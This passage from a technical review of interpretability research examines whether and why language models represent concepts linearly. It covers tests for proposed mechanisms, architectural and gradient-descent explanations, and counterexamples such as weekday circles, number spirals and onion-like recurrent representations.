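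The explanation of how network A computes exclusive-or would be the same if an engineer had set its weights by hand, although there would be no training to explain. If A and B were both trained, one could argue that the hidden layer had to make exclusive-or linearly readable because the output unit can only multiply and add, and training rewarded correct outputs. This is a good explanation of why the concept is linear, but it applies equally to both networks, so it doesn't explain how either one computes exclusive-or.

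General theories of linear representation have this second form. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) derives linear directions from the architecture of language models. It contrasts this approach with that of Jiang and colleagues, who start from next-token prediction and the tendencies of gradient descent. Either theory could be entirely correct without identifying the heads and MLPs that compute whether a given sentence is true.

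Good performance doesn't explain the origin of a representation either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses two-layer linear networks, which can be solved exactly, and finds that networks can compute the same function with different internal representations. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights forced the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, but requiring low error on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not. An explanation of why a hidden layer looks as it does must therefore name a pressure that favours some solutions over others that perform equally well.

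### Tests for a proposed mechanism

The two networks also suggest how to test someone's claim to know how a network computes a linear representation. That person should be able to:

- trace the probe's score back to the input through the network's own weights;
- say which non-linear step makes the concept separable;
- predict where the linear readout will fail;
- predict the effects of interventions on the upstream parts;
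- rebuild the representation from the account alone.

Tracing is easy to begin in a transformer, because the residual stream is a sum. If the embedding is h₀, and attention layer k and MLP k add the vectors aₖ and mₖ, then a probe's score after L layers splits up exactly:

w·h + b = w·h₀ + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a_L + w·m_L) + b

Each term is one part's contribution to the score. The vector w should be the probe's own, not the vector that the concept adds to the stream. In the earlier example, using the concept's vector would have counted happiness as evidence of cats. The split covers only the last step of the computation. What layer 15 adds depends on what the earlier layers did, so the tracing has to continue back to the tokens.

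The network's own weights matter here because several popular tools train a second network to stand in for part of the first. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objects that this requires guessing the form of the computation in advance. Network B is also a perfect stand-in for A on the four inputs. Examining the weights can also reveal a strategy nobody would have guessed. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. By following the size and sign of the weights, they found that the network mostly used negative weights to suppress false matches, rather than the obvious strategy of looking for points that match.

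The non-linear step needs its own test because a sequence of linear maps is itself linear. If no linear probe can read a concept from the embeddings of all the tokens together, but one can read it at layer 15, something non-linear in between made it readable. In network A, the second unit performs this step. The first unit's sum is never negative on the four inputs, so its ReLU does nothing and we could delete it. Network B needs both ReLUs. In a transformer, the candidates are the activation function in each MLP, the softmax that sets the attention weights, and the rescaling before each layer. Some concepts may need no such step, in which case we should say so in the explanation. For example, word vectors already contain the gender of "king" and "queen" in linear form.

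If we know the mechanism, we should also be able to predict where the readout fails. Two half-strength inputs will score as high as a single 1 under A's method but zero under B's. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of evidence because unexpected behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown can indicate a particular algorithm. Similarly, a feature that recognises Arabic by its letters would respond to Persian, which is written in a version of the Arabic alphabet, but one that depends on Arabic grammar should not.

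Interventions on the upstream parts separate the two methods even on the four proper inputs, so the distinction doesn't depend on inputs like (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0), which aren't bits. If we set h₂ to zero, A returns 2 instead of 0 for (1, 1) and is otherwise unaffected, while B returns 0 instead of 1 for (0, 1).

The prediction has to say which inputs will go wrong, and not just how many. Barez and colleagues define a part's necessity as the share of performance lost when it is removed:

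necessity = 1 − (performance without the part) / (performance with it)

If we count any output above 0.5 as "yes", removing h₂ takes both networks from four correct answers to three, so its necessity is 0.25 in each, although their mechanisms differ. Necessity also misleads when a network has backups. Barez and colleagues note that strict necessity is often hard to show because many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. Someone who knows about the backup can predict that removing the main pathway will change little. They would pass a test of prediction, but in a test of necessity the small change would count against their explanation.

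Rebuilding means running the account as a program and comparing its numbers with the network's. One measure is the unexplained variance, 1 − R², which is 0 for a perfect account and 1 for one that always gives the average. Suppose someone claims that network A computes the difference between its inputs, as B does. On the four bit pairs, the unexplained variance in A's output is 0. If inputs can also be 2, making nine possible pairs, it rises to about 2.6, far worse than guessing the average. Comparing the hidden units reveals the error even on the bit pairs. For (1, 1), the account predicts hidden values of (0, 0), but A's are (2, 1). It's therefore important to rebuild the intermediate steps as well as the final representation.

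None of these tests requires a single correct way to divide up the network. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that there must be one, pointing out that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating any of these as the only real level. A researcher might describe the same computation in terms of neurons, attention heads or groups of weights. If two descriptions pass the tests, the choice depends on what the researcher wants to use them for.

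### Tests for a proposed origin

A theory of origins has different things to predict: which concepts become linear, in which layer, and when in training.

Lee and colleagues list findings that such a theory would have to account for. Gender and plurality form directions at the end of Llama-2, but in several models the numbers used in two-digit addition lie on a spiral, and a type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. A theory that predicts directions for every concept is therefore wrong. A theory that covers only the final layer also cannot explain how readability changes across layers. Sentiment becomes harder to read towards the end, whereas probes for time and place improve until about halfway through the network and then level off.

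Researchers can measure when a linear representation forms by saving copies of a model throughout training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all known, and that anyone with access can record every weight. They want a theory that makes quantitative predictions and survives simple, repeatable measurements. Experimenters can also change one ingredient and train again, which tests a theory in a way that fitting it to finished models does not. For example, if word frequencies produce a certain direction, then altering those frequencies in the training text should alter the direction.

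### Must there be a short description?

An explanation containing all this may not be possible. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights. They suspect that although we understand the code, there may be no comparable way to understand the trained network.

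Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and however many we wrote down, the ones we left out would still matter. Much of what people know about the world is also hard to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. No principle would let us derive one of these facts from another, so a network that has learned them must store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed networks were meaningless to human readers.

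They also argue that brains can't be summarized the way physics summarizes a gas. A few quantities such as temperature can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, but each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the brain's whole history. So they recommend, in this report's terms, giving up on the mechanism and explaining the origin instead. They advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn and develop, and suggest that for artificial networks, too, the objective, architecture and learning rule are the most promising things to understand.

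But the origin has no short description either, once the data are included. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset an "undeniably non-compact" component and asks whether our account of vision must include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording accept this and divide the explanation into compact principles and incompressible data. A mechanism can be divided the same way. A network that maps cities to countries may need a table with thousands of entries, but the procedure that looks up an entry and writes it into the residual stream could still be simple. Someone who knew the procedure and could read the table off the weights would pass all five tests, even without having memorized any entries.

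The objection also concerns a working model of everything a network can do, while the tests cover one concept, at one layer, on stated inputs. Some concepts may be as simple as tic-tac-toe, even in a network that also plays Go. How complete the explanation must be depends on its purpose, and someone who only wants a warning when the concept is present may not need a mechanism at all.

The hardest case is a concept that a network computes with many local rules, each good for a few inputs, and no principle that unites them. The network trained on Othello games appears to be a real example, and Freeborn argues that such fragmentation is common in deep learning. Freeborn adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that a real pattern must have a description that is shorter than a list of all the cases and predicts them much better than chance. Concepts can meet this criterion to different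 degrees, which the rebuilding test can measure. We can add rules one at a time and plot how much variance remains unexplained. The curve would drop to zero after a few rules for a concept like tic-tac-toe, but would keep falling slowly for one like Go, however many rules we added. For a concept like Go, researchers could report how long a description would have to be for a given accuracy, which would be a finding about the network rather than a reason to lower the standard for an explanation.

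Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, and they consider mechanistic interpretability intractable if this is false. Some evidence for the conjecture comes from "grokking", which Beckmann and Queloz describe. A network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones, and its internal complexity typically falls at that point, as if a short rule had replaced a long list. However, grokking is best known from small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where a short rule exists, so it tells us little about how networks represent concepts such as balloons.

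## Does the transformer's architecture force concepts to be linear?

A transformer's layers exchange information by adding to the residual stream, and some can read the stream only through a linear map. A concept that has to pass through such a map seems to need a linear form. *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, by Saurez, Lee and Har, formalizes this idea as a theorem and presents linear structure as a necessary consequence of the architecture.

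### The argument from linear interfaces

To read the residual stream, an attention head first computes a weight for each position, which sets how much to take from there. It then multiplies every position's vector h by the same matrix M and adds up the results:

output = a₁Mh₁ + a₂Mh₂ + a₃Mh₃ + …

Once the weights a₁, a₂, a₃ are set, this output is linear in the vectors. The unembedding is linear too. The matrices are the same for all inputs, so a head can't use one for sentences about Paris and another for sentences about Marseille. If it passes on "France" from both, the vectors from both must share something that M picks out.

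The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem makes this precise for features that Saurez and colleagues call communicable. Such a feature has the same value in at least two contexts, and one weighted sum of the interface's outputs gives its numerical value in every context. According to the theorem, the part of the activation vector that carries the feature lies in the same subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) in every context.

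The proof is short. A weighted sum of linear outputs is itself linear, so there is a vector w for which w·h equals the feature's value. If two contexts have the same value, then

w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0

The two vectors must have the same component along w, but they can differ in any direction perpendicular to it. Each vector is therefore the sum of a part along w, which carries the value, and a remainder that doesn't affect this reader. Because w depends only on the feature and the weights, its direction is the same in every context.

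The weakness is that the definition assumes a communicable feature is linearly decodable. This assumption is also very easy to meet for the unembedding. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions has many more unembedding vectors than dimensions, so the vectors probably span the space. If they do, every possible w is a weighted sum of them. A concept then counts as "communicable" whenever a linear probe can read it from the final layer, even if the model never uses it. The theorem describes the form of any concept a linear reader can read, but it doesn't explain which concepts a network puts in that form or how it computes them.

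The theorem also guarantees less than the word "direction" suggests, because w is the vector used to read the concept. As with the cat probe, w can differ from the vector that the concept contributes, and the theorem can hold even when no single steering vector works in every context.

Saurez and colleagues also make the bolder claim that the vector for the token "France" points along the same direction that represents France in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". This requires assuming also that the concept occupies a single direction and that the token expresses little else. They tested the claim without training a classifier, by comparing attention heads' outputs for examples with the outputs for the class names. The best head in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, sorted animals into six classes with 84% accuracy and sentences into six emotions with 52%. In GPT-2 Small the figures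 were 25% and 17%, and guessing would give about 17%. Reporting only the best head makes these results look stronger. The scores suggest that shared directions are common in the larger model but stronger for some concepts than for others, a difference the theorem cannot explain.

### Parts that read non-linearly

An MLP also begins with a linear map, but then applies its activation function. Garg and colleagues quote an argument by Elhage and colleagues that a neuron can select a linearly represented feature in a single step, but not a non-linearly represented one. This is a reason to expect networks to represent features linearly. However, an MLP combines the outputs of thousands of neurons. Network A needed only two neurons to compute exclusive-or, so an MLP can use a concept that is not linearly readable from its input.

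Attention has a non-linear part too. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on come from applying a softmax to products of two activation vectors. A concept can affect which positions a head attends to without being part of what the head copies, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover such concepts.

The rescaling before each layer is less of a problem. It usually subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number. Saurez and colleagues show that this operation turns one fixed direction into another, although the concept's strength then depends on everything else in the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that rescaling may encourage networks to use directions, because information stored in directions survives it. *Geometric and Behavioral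 Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise argues that a constraint on the vector's length pushes information into its direction. But rescaling divides every part of the vector by the same number, so a network could still store information in the relative sizes of two parts.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* also argues that computing the next-token scores probably takes far less information than the residual stream carries. The rest can vary a lot, as long as it barely affects the directions that determine the output. A linear unembedding therefore puts few constraints on information that the model doesn't need for the next token.

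### Replacing the linear readout

If linear readers make concepts linear, replacing one with a non-linear reader should allow concepts to take other forms. Saurez and colleagues tried this with a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97, where a ÷ b is the number c from 0 to 96 for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 97. For example, 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They replaced the linear unembedding with a non-linear MLP and trained a separate linear probe on the same activation vectors, without letting the probe's training change the transformer.

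The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while the linear probe reached about 20% (guessing would give 1%). The number embeddings looked like a scattered cloud. In some runs with other random starting weights, the network instead developed Fourier structure, arranging the numbers on circles so that combining two of them becomes a rotation. The linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

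A linear probe can read an answer represented as a point on a circle. Suppose the answer is at angle θ and the probe vector for each candidate answer k points to that candidate's angle, θₖ. The score for k is then cos(θ − θₖ), which is highest for the right answer.

The MLP runs are more informative than a transformer with an ordinary unembedding would be. If such a transformer answered 95% of the problems correctly, its unembedding would by definition be a linear classifier with 95% accuracy. The networks in the MLP runs still had a residual stream and attention heads that copied information linearly, but this did not make the answer linearly readable. When Fourier structure did appear, the output layer had not required it, so something else must have favoured it in those runs, perhaps the loss function or gradient descent.

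### More concepts than dimensions

Another argument for linear structure is based on models having fewer dimensions than tokens. With 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, most tokens can't have a direction at right angles to all the others. Saurez and colleagues argue that the most efficient solution is to build the tokens' vectors from a smaller set of shared directions, such as one for "mammal" that both "cat" and "dog" use. Sharing causes errors only when several concepts are active at once, and a given text involves few concepts. However, they assume a linear readout in their proof, and the only alternative they consider is a separate direction for every token. The proof therefore explains why tokens would share directions only if we already accept that concepts are directions.

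Superposition works because high-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. Garg and colleagues construct them by setting each of a vector's d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. Each vector has length 1, and its dot product with any other is usually close to zero. Suppose that all these dot products are smaller than μ, that at most k concepts are active, and that no concept's strength exceeds 1. Using a concept's own vector as its probe then gives its strength with an error of less than kμ. A set of m such vectors exists whenever

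m < e^(dμ²/4)

With 4,096 dimensions, five active concepts, and an allowed error of 0.5, the most that still separates absent (0) from present (1), μ is 0.1 and the formula guarantees room for about 28,000 concepts. Doubling the dimensions squares this number, to about 780 million. Doubling the active concepts instead halves μ and lowers the guarantee to 12, which is useless because 4,096 concepts could each have their own perpendicular direction. Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of linear probes does much better as k grows. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't help much.

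These results show that a layer can hold a very large number of linearly readable concepts as long as few are active at once. But linear probes need more dimensions than non-linear decoders, so if saving dimensions were all that mattered, a network would do better with a code that linear probes can't read. Linear structure must therefore have another explanation, such as how easily the next layer can use it.

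The results imply little about the angles between concepts. Unrelated concepts need not have perpendicular directions, though people often assume they must, and Garg and colleagues construct a case in which they don't. Their construction uses nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂, …, p and q. Concept i contributes cᵢ + 3p to the activation vector, and its probe is cᵢ + 3q. All the contributions point in roughly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.9 between any two, and so do all the probes. Each concept's contribution is almost perpendicular to its own probe, with a cosine of about 0.1. The probes still work because the large shared parts, 3p and 3q, are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ.

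Linear readability requires each concept's probe to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* concepts' contributions. If the probes and contributions all have lengths of at most about 1, we get the more familiar picture, in which each concept's probe and contribution nearly coincide and different concepts are nearly perpendicular.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assumed the linear representation hypothesis and derived its consequences. They proved that if every activation vector is a sum of at most K vectors from a list of M, and the inputs are varied enough, then any shorter list describing the same activations needs at least 2K vectors for some inputs. From this theory they predicted that small sparse autoencoders would find many of the same directions as large ones, and they tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the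 directions found by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 entries also appeared in autoencoders of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries.

This is evidence that the directions don't just reflect the size of the autoencoder. It can't show that every concept is a direction, because a sparse autoencoder describes everything as a sum of directions. Peng and colleagues concede that their theorem does not prove the postulate, and that the theorem's conclusion is so strong that a sceptic could use it as an argument against the hypothesis.

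### Circles and spirals

Researchers have also looked for counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. What a counterexample refutes depends on whether the hypothesis gives each concept a single direction or, in broader versions like Olah's, allows several dimensions.

The circle of weekdays contradicts the narrow version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent (as latitude and longitude might be) or never active together (such as breeds of dog). A circle can't be split in either way. For example, if you know one coordinate of a point on a circle, the other has at most two possible values, so the coordinates are not independent.

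Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave the models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. On 144 similar problems about months, Mistral solved 125 and Llama solved 143. They then moved the first day or month to another place on its circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so having a circle does not imply that a model can calculate with it.

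A circle lies in a plane, and a linear probe can read both coordinates of any point on it, so a circle is compatible with the broader version of the hypothesis. In Yao and colleagues' framework, a concept can also correspond to a plane instead of a line, and any invertible linear change of coordinates keeps lines as lines and planes as planes.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests that the weekday circle is less continuous than it looks. Moving the representation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed later layers near each weekday, but changed them quickly in between. The gaps between days also do not seem to represent times of day. Mentioning a clock time shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" had a similar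 effect. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Sentences that were uncertain about the day didn't produce representations in the gaps between the days' spokes either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed near one of the two days' spokes and moved towards the centre. When the sentence gave both days equal weight, the representation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Distance from the centre thus behaves like the strength of an ordinary one-dimensional feature, with one direction per day. But the seven directions share a plane, so they aren't independent. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how reliably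 a weak response to small changes identifies the states a model normally uses. Correlations in the training data may explain why the days are arranged in a circle.

The shape of a representation also doesn't determine how the model computes with it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating half a turn. It does the addition with the features it uses for ordinary addition, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. This needn't conflict with the earlier interventions, because moving a month around its circle changes the number the model starts from, whichever way it does the addition.

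Numbers combine circles with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation vector for a number a from 0 to 99 as a fixed matrix times this list:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry grows steadily. Each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle once every T numbers, so the pair for T = 10 tracks the last digit. Together, the entries form a generalised helix, or spiral.

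To test whether the language model GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it addition problems and replaced the vector for the first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21 on average at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real vector for that number. Keeping only the nine directions along which the real vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same complexity raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably contains something the helix leaves out.

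The spiral refutes the claim that a number is a point on a single line, but not the broader version of the hypothesis. The formula is a matrix times a list, so suitable linear probes can recover both the approximate size of the number and the position of its last digit on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong form, which requires all features to be universal, scalable and disentangled directions, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Circles and spirals are good evidence against that form, but they are not evidence that transformers store concepts in ways linear probes cannot read.

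### Storing position as size

Stronger counterexamples come from recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. If each position in the sequence had its own subspace, researchers could change one symbol by replacing only the part of the state in that position's subspace.

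This worked in large networks but failed completely in small ones, even though they repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly. Csordás and colleagues noticed that in the small networks, the gates that let in new information closed gradually as the sequence went on. They proposed that these networks give each symbol a direction and store its position as a size, with the first symbol largest and each later one smaller, like the layers of an onion.

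The decimal 0.372 stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 in a similar way. To decode it, you read the first digit, subtract its value, 0.3, and continue with what is left. No linear probe can read the second digit from the whole number, because a linear function of one number can only rise or fall steadily, while the second digit cycles repeatedly from 0 to 9 as the number grows. The small networks decode their states in much the same way. They output the symbol stored at the largest magnitude, receive it back as their next input, and remove it from the state.

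Csordás and colleagues tested this by changing a symbol's direction while keeping the magnitude for its position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of state vector | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbours | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
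| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

In networks of size 64, linear probes and small MLP probes also failed to read the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

Onions contradict both versions of the hypothesis if it covers all concepts in all neural networks. The hypothesis could still hold for all concepts in transformers, where Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions could occur but did not look for them. Onions also suit only information that the network needs in a fixed order, and the larger recurrent networks learned linear solutions.

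The small networks had a linear output layer, as transformers do. That layer required each symbol to be linearly readable only when the network output it. A transformer's unembedding imposes the same limited requirement, since it uses only the final layer's vector to score the next token.

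## Do the training objective and gradient descent produce linear structure?

The output layer in Saurez and colleagues' division experiment did not require the circles that appeared in some runs, so something in training must have favoured them. One candidate is the objective. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The other candidate is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Many sets of weights can achieve the same loss, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others, a tendency called its implicit bias.

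Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that the training objective and the implicit bias of gradient descent together lead models to represent concepts linearly.

### A simplified language model

Jiang and colleagues describe each token by a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal, male and plural, and assume no two tokens have the same list. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male, so either "king" or "queen" could follow.

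Every context d has a vector f(d), and every token has a vector g. In a real transformer, these would be the final activation vector and the token's vector in the unembedding. As in Park and colleagues' proof, the difference between two token vectors reads off the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = log [P(king | d) / P(queen | d)]

A concept counts as linear here if all its differences, such as king − queen and man − woman, point the same way.

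### Equal odds give parallel differences

Suppose that whenever a context leaves gender open, a male word is 1.5 times as likely as its female counterpart, whatever else the context settles. For every such context, a well-trained model then has

f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41

f(d)·(g(man) − g(woman)) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Both difference vectors have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to all the context vectors. If we ignore those directions, the differences are identical and therefore parallel. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any concept whose odds stay the same across the contexts that don't determine its value. Earlier theories of word vectors relied on similar assumptions about probability ratios.

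The result has two weaknesses. If male and female words are equally likely, the logarithm is zero and the difference vectors have no component in the directions that the theorem covers, so everything that distinguishes "king" from "queen" lies outside those directions. The theorem also requires the right odds between words that cannot come next, such as "man" and "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a". In this simplified model both words have probability zero there, so the training data do not determine their ratio.

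Constant odds are a strong requirement too. They hold if concepts are statistically independent, but the odds for gender differ between a text about nurses and one about generals. Jiang and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to a concept that depends directly on n others. That concept's difference vectors lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, again ignoring some directions. This space is a line when n = 0 and has up to eight dimensions when n = 3. When n = 12 the limit is 4,096, which is no restriction in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

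### A hidden classification task

Jiang and colleagues' other argument does without equal odds and looks at contexts that do settle the concept. After a context that settles "male", the probability of "queen" should be zero, and after one that settles "female", the probability of "king" should be zero. Write v for g(king) − g(queen), m for the vector of a context that settles only "male", and f for the vector of one that settles only "female". The ratio of the wrong word's probability to the right word's is e^(−m·v) in the male context and e^(f·v) in the female one. Training pushes both towards zero, so it lowers

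loss = e^(−m·v) + e^(f·v)

This is also the loss of a linear classifier with weights v that should give m a positive score and f a negative one. No finite v makes the loss zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening v as long as training continues. Soudry and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that the direction of v approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the worse-classified of the two points as far as possible on its correct side. That direction depends on m and f but not on where v started. The vector for man − woman is trained with the same m and f, so it approaches the same direction.

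We can follow this in two dimensions. Let m = (1, 1) and f = (−1, 1), for which the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). Suppose king − queen starts at (0, 2) and man − woman at (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. With very small steps, the first coordinate of each grows while the second moves toward zero. When the first coordinate reaches 3, the second is about 0.18 for king − queen and −0.06 for man − woman, and the cosine between them has risen from −1 to 0.997. The vectors also grow more slowly as they lengthen, taking roughly 150 times as long to go from 5 to 10 as to reach 5.

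So far the context vectors have stayed fixed. When gradient descent trains them too, they line up with the token differences. The simplest case is a pair of vectors u and v with loss e^(−u·v). Each step adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. This stretches the sum u + v and shrinks the difference u − v, until both vectors point almost exactly along the sum. Jiang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole set of token pairs, assuming that all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, which is approximately true of random vectors in many dimensions. The "male" and "female" contexts then differ along the same direction as "king" and "queen". So the vector used to read the concept from a context is also the one to add for steering, unlike in the earlier example of cats and happiness.

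*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarizes results by Thrampoulidis and by Zhao and colleagues. In linear models with fixed context vectors, gradient descent fits the odds among the tokens that can follow a context, while the weights keep growing along a direction that separates those tokens from all the others. If the context vectors can change too, the part of the solution that depends only on which tokens can follow comes to dominate as training continues. This suggests that in a network trained for a long time, the margin between possible and impossible tokens matters more than the odds among the possible ones. But hardly any continuation is strictly impossible in real text, so dividing tokens into possible and impossible is an idealisation.

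### What the theorems assume

The maximum-margin theorem covers only part of next-token prediction. It assumes fixed context vectors, considers only contexts that determine one concept and nothing else, and replaces the full cross-entropy with the simple exponentials above. Its extension allows the context vectors to be trained but keeps the other simplifications. Jiang and colleagues present this as a subproblem that reveals a tendency, not as an analysis of the whole training process.

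Other parts of the task can move the vectors in other directions. In an example with three concepts, training on a limited set of contexts gave the second concept one direction when the first was present and another when it was absent. Training on more varied contexts removed this dependence.

Jiang and colleagues tested the whole task on artificial data with three to seven concepts that depended on each other in random ways. They hid some of the values and trained a model to fill them in. The average cosine between a concept's difference vectors was 0.97 to 1.00 for tokens and 0.97 to 0.99 for contexts. Because the concepts were not independent, equal odds cannot explain this alignment, which supports the argument from gradient descent. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, gave values above 0.9. When some combinations of concepts never occurred, as in real language, the token differences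 stayed reasonably parallel but the context differences became less parallel.

In Llama-2, the alignment was much weaker. Jiang and colleagues took the same book passages in French and Spanish, averaged the differences between their final activation vectors, and compared the result with 27 directions computed from pairs of words. The best matches were related language concepts, as the theory predicts. This partial alignment supports the theory, but less strongly than they claim, because the theorem predicts a cosine approaching 1, and a ranking of weak similarities would fit many other theories.

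They also conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. This conclusion is too broad, because the dot product inside the softmax is itself a linear unembedding. In the division experiment, replacing this layer with a non-linear one produced runs in which a linear probe mostly failed. The conclusion applies to any architecture that ends with a linear unembedding and a softmax.

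For the question of mechanism, the most important assumption is that f is a lookup table, with one entry for all contexts that settle the same concepts. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" and "Whoever sits on the throne is a" share a vector because the theory takes the concepts they settle as given, whereas a transformer has to compute them from the words. If exclusive-or were one of the concepts, the theory could not distinguish networks A and B, because the table would contain the result but neither method of computing it. The theorems therefore offer an explanation of how training produces the format of the final vectors, but they leave out the whole computation from text to representation. They cannot describe a network whose computation changes during training, like the one in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, which memorises facts before it learns to separate true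 statements from false ones.

### How parallel the differences become

We can also infer little about networks that stop training earlier from a limit reached after infinite training. In practice, the alignment between a concept's difference vectors can rise, then fall and level off well below 1. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculated exactly how this alignment changes throughout training, using a network simple enough to make that possible.

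Their objects have a shape s (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and a colour c (+1 for red, −1 for blue). The average hidden vectors of the four kinds of object can always be written as

h(s, c) = m + s·a + c·b + sc·e

Here m is the overall average, a is the effect of shape, b is the effect of colour and e is their interaction. The product sc is −1 when exactly one of the two values is +1, so e carries the exclusive-or of shape and colour. A red square differs from a red circle by 2(a + e), and a blue square differs from a blue circle by 2(a − e). The cosine between these differences is the parallelism score, α. If a and e are perpendicular, as Yang and colleagues assume, then

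α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |e|² / |a|²

Here a is the signal mode and e is the interaction mode. α is 1 when there is no interaction, 0 when the interaction is as strong as the signal, and negative when the interaction is stronger. The same ratio can be calculated for the network's inputs (νx) and target outputs (νy).

The network has one hidden layer and no non-linear function, and it minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. Yang and colleagues also assume that the output weights are always the best possible for the current hidden layer, with a penalty on their size, and that the data are symmetric enough for each mode to develop separately. If λ is the strength of a mode in the hidden layer, suitably scaled, and x and y are its strengths in the inputs and the targets, then

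rate of change of λ ∝ x·y·λ / (1 + λ)²

Early in training, when λ is small, this is exponential growth at a speed set by the product xy. Once λ is large, the rate is close to xy/λ, so λ grows like the square root of xy times the training time. The ratio of the interaction's strength to the signal's then approaches √(νx·νy), which gives the final score:

α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

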